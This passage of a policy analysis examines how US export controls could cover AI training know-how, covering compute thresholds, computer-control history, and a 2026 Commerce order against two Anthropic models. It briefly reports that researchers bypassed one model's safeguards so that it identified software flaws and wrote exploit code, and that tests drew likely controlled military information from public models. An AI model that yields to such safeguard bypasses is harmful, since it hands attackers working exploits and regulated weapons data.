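A faster and better-known figure instead measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. The longer report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the fall at about 47 per cent a quarter across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

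The price of running a finished model depends on hardware prices and competition as well as on methods. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that prices for the most cost-effective models were falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then limited the analysis to open models, which carry little markup because any company can host them, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. The remaining fall, which they attributed to better methods of inference, was about 3-fold a year.

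*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result beside two others, giving halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their closeness is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the 8-month figure is for training compute and the 7.5-month figure is for inference.

The two rates can diverge because developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. In distillation, for example, a small model can answer cheaply only after someone has trained a large teacher model. An official who put the 13-fold figure into the decay formula would conclude that 10^26 operations shrink to 5.9 × 10^23 in two years, about a twentieth of the result for an eight-month halving time. Price would be the right measure only for an entry whose control parameter was the cost of running a model.

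### Too much, too little, or no longer secret

A fixed threshold can miss capable models, as the decay formula describes, but it can also cover too many. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that uses a tenth of the threshold today will cross it in about 20 months. An entry written for a handful of leading laboratories would then also apply to their less advanced competitors.

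Officials would have to raise a compute threshold to exclude models that have become ordinary, but lower it to include capable models trained more efficiently. Two years after BIS wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer that started out training models with 6 × 10^24 operations would have crossed it. Another developer could match the original controlled models with 1.25 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold.

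The right correction depends on the purpose of the control. If BIS wants to stop the spread of a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the ability doesn't become safer when more companies have it. If BIS wants to preserve a lead over rivals, the threshold should rise as the best models improve. Foreign availability complicates the first case, and was BIS's reason for leaving weaker models out of 4E091.

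An entry also goes out of date when the knowledge it protects stops being secret. This can happen at any level of compute, so changing the compute threshold can't fix it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. After that lag, an entry for weights with a given ability still restricts exporters, even though anyone can download a substitute.

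Know-how can stay secret after the ability it produces becomes widely available, because a developer can release an open model without disclosing how it was trained. A rival might download a model as good as the one the sample recipe produced and still need three times the compute to train the next one. Publishing the recipe would end the control automatically, but if a foreign laboratory finds it independently and keeps it secret, BIS has no obvious way to learn that the control no longer serves its purpose.

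### How the computer thresholds changed

The United States has spent decades maintaining a numerical threshold for a fast-moving technology in its export controls on high-performance computers. In the 1990s it measured these computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *Export Controls* that a higher figure indicated greater raw speed but not how well a machine would perform a given task. Training compute likewise doesn't indicate how well an AI model will perform a given task.

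The government relaxed export controls on computers in 1996, relying on a Stanford University study. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them. In July 1999 the executive branch announced plans for higher thresholds, which GAO (1999) reviewed. The executive branch justified the new levels by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", although no law or regulation defined either term.

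The increases then came quickly. The table gives the level above which exports to countries such as China, India and Russia needed a licence.

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |
| 2011 | 1.5 weighted teraflops |
| 2016 | 16 weighted teraflops |

The October 2000 level appears in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. That rule set a higher limit of 45,000 MTOPS for a group of countries that officials were less concerned about. The threshold for China, India and Russia rose almost sevenfold in about 15 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis, noting that the official report on the last of these increases had focused on the computers' availability.

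Raising the MTOPS limit did not address clustering, in which a buyer links many uncontrolled computers to exceed the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and so could not prevent this. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure that also failed to account for new processor designs. A Commerce Department advisory committee had considered three alternatives, none of which solved the clustering problem. GAO recommended that Commerce convene an expert panel to find a better approach, but GAO lists the recommendation as closed with no action taken.

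The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced the measure with Adjusted Peak Performance on 24 April 2006. The new formula multiplies each processor's maximum speed, in trillions of 64-bit operations a second, by 0.9 for a vector processor, which works on many numbers at once, or by 0.3 for any other kind, and adds the results. A machine with 200 non-vector processors that each perform 15 billion operations a second would score 200 × 0.015 × 0.3 = 0.9, just above the new threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the official case for that threshold still didn't fully meet the requirements of a 1998 defence law.

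The government took more than five years after GAO's warning to replace a measure that experts had called invalid. It could change the number much faster. President Clinton announced an increase on 10 January 2001, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) appeared in the Federal Register nine days later. For AI, this suggests that choosing between operations, benchmark scores and compute-equivalent gain matters more than choosing the first number, because officials are likely to have to keep the measure longer than the number.

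The computer controls are an incomplete guide to AI controls because their threshold only had to go up, to exclude machines that had become ordinary. Discovering a better way to build the next computer didn't make a 1996 computer any faster. A threshold for AI models may also have to come down, which would impose licences on companies that didn't previously need them. Those companies would have good reason to object, whereas computer makers welcomed each increase.

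### Ways to keep an entry current

| Device | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular international review | About forty Wassenaar governments by consensus, then each government for its own list | Usually a year between reviews, plus months to write national rules |
| Delegated power to change a number | The president or one agency | Days or weeks, if officials already agree |
| Expiry date | The agency, which has to renew the entry or let it lapse | Fixed in advance |
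| Threshold tied to public models or methods | Nobody once the rule is in force, but somebody has to do the measuring | Immediate in law |

The Wassenaar process can be fairly quick. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, the governments agreed on Adjusted Peak Performance in December 2005, and the US rule followed within five months. The next increase took longer. The rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* implemented an agreement of December 2009, but the president's report to Congress on the new level was dated 7 February 2011. After the 2015 meeting, the report went to Congress on 1 June 2016, according to the Bureau. With a halving time of eight months, a fourteen-month delay alone makes a compute threshold wrong by a factor of 3.4.

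A law can require a review of its definitions without letting the reviewer change them. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold itself. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

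Delegated power is the best of these devices for changing a number, because it is fast and can raise or lower it. Its weakness, which GAO found repeatedly, is that officials can make a large change with little analysis. A law could require the agency to publish the halving time it assumed and the evidence for it, which would let outsiders check the arithmetic without learning any laboratory's methods.

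Expiry dates force officials to reconsider an entry, as with the one-year term of the temporary entry 0D521, but they don't keep the definition accurate in the meantime. With an eight-month halving time, a compute threshold is wrong by a factor of 2.8 after one year and 23 after three. If officials miss the deadline, useful entries lapse along with obsolete ones. An expiry date suits a named technique better than a number, because a technique is likely to become public, and the control should then end by default.

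Tying a threshold to public knowledge avoids the deadline. The rising floor in 4E091 worked this way, but because it could never fall, it could not extend controls to efficient new models.

A drafter could write the decay formula into the entry so that the threshold falls automatically. With an eight-month halving time, it would drop to 1.25 × 10^25 operations after two years. But if the true halving time were 3.6 months, the threshold would still be about 12 times too high. If it were 18 months, the threshold would be about three times too low and would cover models less capable than BIS intended. The entry would also affect more companies as the threshold fell and their training compute grew. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a developer using only 7.4 × 10^23 operations today, less than a hundredth of the original threshold, would reach the lower one in two years.

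For know-how, a baseline tied to public methods is more useful. The draft entry covers methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 or more over the best published one, and the sample recipe starts with a gain of 3. If published methods become 1.5 times as efficient and the recipe doesn't benefit from the improvement, its gain falls to 2, and any further progress takes it off the list. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, this happens after about five months. If the recipe works equally well on top of the new methods, its gain stays at 3 and the control continues, as it should. The entry would adjust by itself, but an exporter would have to repeat the expensive test runs to know when the control had ended.

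### Rulemaking and the life of a secret

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing 4E091, but the formal removal came 18 months later, in November 2026. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen to about 1/5 of its starting level if it halved every eight months, and to about 1/33 at Ho's best guess of the rate.

The delay is weak evidence of how fast the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can legally act, because the bureau never enforced the rule and had no urgent need to delete it. The final step can be quick. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the rule that removed 4E091 for public inspection only three days before it took effect, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Deciding what to write is the slow part, and BIS used the same document to introduce a complicated new control on data centres.

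A new entry for a training method would require at least as much thought, and the method might not stay valuable that long. The sample recipe's lead is 13 months if the halving time is eight months, less than six months at Ho's best guess, and about 29 months at the slowest rate in the table. If BIS took 18 months to write an entry, only the slowest rate would leave the recipe with any lead when the control began. A rule begun on the day OpenAI released o1-preview would have had to take effect within about four months to precede DeepSeek's publication of its own reasoning method.

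BIS could update its list faster by drafting an entry for a whole class of methods before it knew of any particular one, as it did for gate-all-around transistors, and then changing only a number or a date when needed. In the meantime, it can also write to a single company, which avoids the delay of a new entry. But an entry drafted in advance has to describe methods that don't exist yet, so it would have to be broad and would restrict ordinary research from its first day.

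## Rules that name a company, a model or an end use instead

A government that can't describe a training technique, or can't wait for a description, can restrict a named company, a named product or a particular use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two of its models. The order was not based on any list entry or control parameter, and the department withdrew it 18 days later.

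### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

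On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

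He cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation, section 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation applies to any item subject to the export rules, even if it is not on the control list, so BIS could use the regulation without a list entry for AI models.

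Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex "at any time".

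On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

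### Speed and discretion

The first letter arrived three days after the models came out, far sooner than BIS could have written an entry. The controls ended within 18 days, whereas BIS took 18 months to remove 4E091. Neither letter contained a technical description that rivals could copy or a number that would go out of date.

But by naming two products, the department avoided deciding which other models were equally dangerous. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts of the problem. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them.

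Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Lutnick's letter contained no findings to compare it with. A capability threshold would have required BIS to decide whether GPT-5.5 met it too. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

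Four members of Congress from both parties asked about this on 18 June in a twelve-question letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to one model, whether the department had evaluated all models by the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the controls. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

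Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House budget hearing that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, July 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said BIS doesn't necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters. He added that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, which is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

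That answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify a company directly, but it doesn't settle the question about the 2018 act, the other power Lutnick had cited. At the hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Representative Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement.

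Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the president's June executive order on AI, which set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. This gives developers a reason to cooperate but doesn't define which models are too capable to release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day of the second Anthropic letter. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government reviews unsustainable.

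A letter can give other companies more guidance than this. In August 2022, about six weeks before BIS published general rules for advanced chips, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China. The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips with roughly the A100's performance or better, so a competitor that learned of it could measure its own chips against the A100. The names "Mythos" and "Fable" gave OpenAI no such benchmark. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still publish a temporary entry, in the same series as 0D521, once it works out which technical properties of AI models concern it.

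### A letter about the sample recipe

The June order restricted exports of two Anthropic models but did not cover training know-how, so it would not have stopped an Anthropic engineer from explaining how the company had trained them.

BIS could instead send a letter telling the laboratory with the sample recipe that it needs a licence to export "the training method in your internal memo of 3 March, in any form". This wording identifies the recipe exactly and covers it whether it is shared as code, in a configuration file or in conversation. BIS could add the 39 failed schedules in one more line. The laboratory would find this letter easier to obey than Anthropic found its own, because an employer knows its engineers' nationalities much better than an online service knows its users'.

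Wording the letter this way would also keep the recipe secret if the letter leaked. Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Lutnick sent it. If BIS had described a training method in a similar letter, the method could have reached every foreign laboratory that week.

BIS has to know the recipe exists before it can send a letter. Fable 5 was a public product, and researchers at another company reported the problem. But nobody outside the laboratory can test an unpublished training method, and government testers who examine a finished model would probably not notice it. BIS would also need grounds for thinking the recipe might reach a military-intelligence user. A second laboratory that had found the same method could still export it until it received its own letter.

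### Whether access to a model is an export

The June order also depended on a disputed idea of what counts as an export. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model releases neither. The user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one because it doesn't reveal the technology.

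Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The firm also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 that would give BIS power over remote access. The opinions are the better evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

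The government's most likely reply is that access allows distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, access might amount to a slow release of the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy from software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version called object code, which people can hardly read. Experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access a controlled release.

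The legal analogy is good, but distillation may be the more practical way to copy something valuable, as DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models showed. Still, distillation copies a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. A laboratory that distilled a model trained with the sample recipe would still not know the order of the training data or the learning rate at each stage. Access controls can therefore slow the copying of a model's abilities but do little to protect the recipe.

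Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a foreigner who uses an online model gets access to a capability across the border, while the technology stays in the United States. A company can withdraw that access, as Anthropic did within hours. But a foreign engineer who has learned the sample recipe keeps that knowledge, so a later order can only stop further transfers.

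The Harvard Law Review essay suggests another defence, that the export rules exclude widely published software. If access to Fable 5 transferred the software, Anthropic had arguably published it to a vast audience, which would take it outside the rules. If access transferred nothing, there was no export. The argument would not work for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. A ruling might have settled some of these questions. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from its lawyers, Spencer Fane. The government could therefore make the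 same argument about access again.

### A model's answers as technology

Even if access to a model isn't a release, the model's answers might be technology. Rozenshtein notes that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack could meet the legal definition of technology. The user plainly receives the answer, so there is no doubt about release. An answer on how to build intrusion software might fall under an existing entry, 4E001.c.

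This theory doesn't fit the June order well. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, Lutnick named the models but did not mention their answers or identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Until someone asks for an answer, there is also only potential access to technology. The theory could justify blocking particular kinds of answer, but a ban on all foreign use would also block recipes and travel advice.

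Some evidence suggests that models can produce controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four leading US developers. The testers worked with a specialist who had analysed for the State Department which items fall under the arms-export rules. They asked straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need a licence.

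The tests show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Nobody built the equipment to check whether the answers were right. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. The tests concerned the State Department's arms rules, which are separate from the Commerce Control List.

Just Security argues that the developer should usually count as the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer might be responsible even for an answer that a user obtained by trickery. The exclusion for published information doesn't always help, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something new, and an answer written for one user isn't a publication.

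Suppose a foreign engineer asks a US model how to make a training run cheaper, and the answer contains the sample recipe. The answer would be unpublished technology, and the developer would arguably have exported it. But the answer would be EAR99, because the three-question test requires a listed parent item and no AI model is on the list. If BIS created an entry that covered the recipe, the developer would have to recognise such an answer before the user saw it. Just Security notes that classifying technical information can take an expert hours and depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate.

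### Help with military training runs

An end-use control avoids classifying the knowledge and asks what the recipient will do with it. BIS explained how its existing end-use controls apply to AI training on 13 May 2025, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). The statement concerns AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A licence may be necessary for three kinds of activity:

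1. exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a cloud provider, that will use them to train models for businesses based in those countries;
2. transferring chips that are already abroad to that use;
3. providing support or services, as a "U.S. person", that may assist such training.

Of these rules, only those that name an end use are useful for controlling know-how. They restrict support by US persons, who include citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone physically in the United States. Because the control applies to support, nobody has to show that the person passed on listed technology. An American who spent a month helping a Chinese military-intelligence agency train a model could need a licence even if every method came from a published paper. The control would cover the sample recipe in any form, along with advice about the 39 failed schedules and the tacit skill of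 rescuing an unstable run.

The control depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Exporters can't avoid the control by refusing to look at the evidence. The statement is not entirely clear about what they must know. Its general condition requires knowledge that the model will have a military-intelligence or weapons use, but its descriptions of the three activities mention only training for a company based in a listed country. The general condition should govern because it reflects the regulations that the statement interprets. A cautious company might still treat any large training project for a Chinese customer as a warning sign.

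The end-use control doesn't cover most of the trade in training methods. If a Chinese company wants the sample recipe for its shopping assistant and there is no sign of a military purpose, the control doesn't apply. The company could still use the recipe for a military model two years later. An inspector can check whether exported chips are still where the exporter shipped them, but has nothing to inspect after an engineer has taught someone a method.

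### Rented computing power

The rule BIS issued in November 2026 drops the military condition, but it controls advanced chips and related software and technology instead of help with training. Under its new section 744.24, exporters need a licence when they know a data centre will supply more than 12 million units of aggregate processing performance to companies based in China and the other listed countries. Morrison Foerster explain that the total covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. If a data centre starts supplying such a company later, that change of use can also require a licence. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

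In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists "algorithmic theft" among the dangers of advanced AI but adds no control on algorithms. The technology it covers is know-how for the chips, not methods for training a model on them.

However, controls on computing power and know-how affect each other. A company that rents exactly 12 million units would need just over four years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, but with the sample recipe it could train an equally good model in about 17 months. For that company, a leak of the recipe would have the same effect as tripling the limit.

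The company could also run its own search for the recipe. Suppose it rents 11 million units at each of three data centres that aren't linked, so none is above the limit. At full speed, each could run one trial of 10^24 operations in about 17 days, and together they could finish the 40 trials that led to the recipe in about eight months. In practice it would perhaps take twice as long, since chips rarely run at full speed. The search is easy to divide this way because the experiments are independent, unlike the parts of a single large training run.

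The two end-use controls apply to quite different transactions.

| Transaction | May 2025 statement | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A US engineer teaches the sample recipe to a Chinese company, knowing it is for a military-intelligence model | May need a licence | Not covered |
| The engineer teaches it for a shopping assistant, with no sign of military use | Not covered | Not covered |
| An exporter ships chips to a data centre in Japan, knowing it will supply the company with 20 million units for a chatbot | Not covered | Needs a licence |
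| The company uses the recipe on 11 million rented units to train the chatbot | Not covered | Not covered |

### Everything a designated developer holds

BIS could control know-how more broadly, without describing it, by designating certain developers and covering whatever they know about training. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a similar approach for AI safety law in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They argued that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the largest developers as companies, and suggested R&D spending as a possible trigger. California's SB 53 already partly does this, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

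Their proposal concerns safety duties, but a drafter could adapt it to export control:

> Unpublished "technology" for training artificial intelligence models, created by a developer named in the supplement.

If the supplement named the laboratory that has the sample recipe, the entry would cover the recipe from the day its authors thought of it, along with the failed schedules. No one would have to measure the recipe's gain, wait for a large training run or decide whether the recipe was "required", provided BIS said that test didn't apply. Foreign laboratories would learn nothing new from a public list of companies, and officials could add a name more easily than revise a technical measure.

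The entry would also cover every minor training tool the laboratory wrote, such as its private program for removing duplicate web pages. That is as broad as the wide reading of "required", but it affects perhaps ten companies instead of the whole industry. Those companies can afford export lawyers, and most already restrict access to their methods.

Their foreign employees would be a bigger problem, because ordinary technical conversation with them would become a deemed export. Lutnick's second letter addressed a similar problem by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff. BIS could exempt employees who work under a technology control plan, which Just Security describes as a standard arrangement in universities and defence companies. These plans include staff screening, access records, training and audits. They protect the whole organisation, much as RAND's security levels do, so nobody has to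 classify each idea before discussing it.

The word "created" leaves out any method the laboratory buys from a start-up. Changing it to "created or held" would include the method, but the start-up would then need a licence to export its own product because the laboratory had bought it. An engineer who leaves the laboratory would still be subject to the entry and would have to separate the laboratory's methods from general skill. Courts make that distinction in trade-secret cases, usually after hearing months of evidence.

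Officials would also have to keep the list of names up to date. A new company with 30 excellent researchers could find the sample recipe before its revenue or spending was large enough for officials to notice. Officials could also designate a company for political reasons, or leave out one with good connections. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, but the June letters included neither.

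### Know-how defined by its secrecy

A definition could instead use the fact that developers hide their best methods. American trade-secret law already protects information whose owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and which has economic value because others don't know it. It has never needed a list of techniques. An export entry could borrow the idea:

> Unpublished "technology" about training a developer's most capable models, where the developer takes reasonable measures to keep it secret.

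The sample recipe fits this entry well because the laboratory restricts access to it, uses it for its leading model and would lose an advantage if a competitor learned it. The entry says "about training" instead of "used to train", so it covers the failed schedules too. The entry needs no compute threshold or benchmark, and the control ends when someone publishes the method. If BIS had written such an entry before OpenAI released o1-preview, the entry would have covered OpenAI's unpublished reasoning method without naming reinforcement learning or guessing how the method worked.

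Trade-secret law wouldn't replace an export control, because it punishes people who take or disclose a secret without the owner's permission, whereas an export control also applies when the owner wants to sell. Trade-secret prosecutions can also be slow. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the US government dropped its charges against the Chinese company Pangang in July 2026. The case is limited evidence against a secrecy-based export control, since much of the litigation concerned how to prosecute a foreign state-owned company, and an export control would mainly apply to people and companies within reach of American courts.

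Almost every company has a most capable model and keeps something about it secret, so the draft would also cover the phone-bill chatbot. BIS could limit the draft to designated developers, which would combine the two approaches. It would still cover the duplicate-page program, because large laboratories keep nearly all their code private.

A narrower version might cover only know-how that a developer restricts within its own staff. If 60 of 2,000 employees can open the sample recipe but everyone can open the duplicate-page program, the entry would cover only the recipe. An engineer could check this in seconds by looking at the file's access settings. But the developer could then escape the control by giving all 2,000 employees access to the recipe, which would make it easier to steal. To prevent this, BIS would have to set minimum security standards separately.

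Developers could also end the control by publishing. A laboratory that couldn't get a licence to share the recipe with a foreign partner might put it on its website, where every rival could read it. Most companies wouldn't give away an advantage for one contract, but a company that already planned to publish in six months might publish early.

The definition covers only secrets that a developer knows it has. If a public AI model worked out the sample recipe in answer to a foreign user's question, the model's developer might have no record that the method was valuable. The developer would have taken no measures to keep the method secret, so the entry would not cover the answer.
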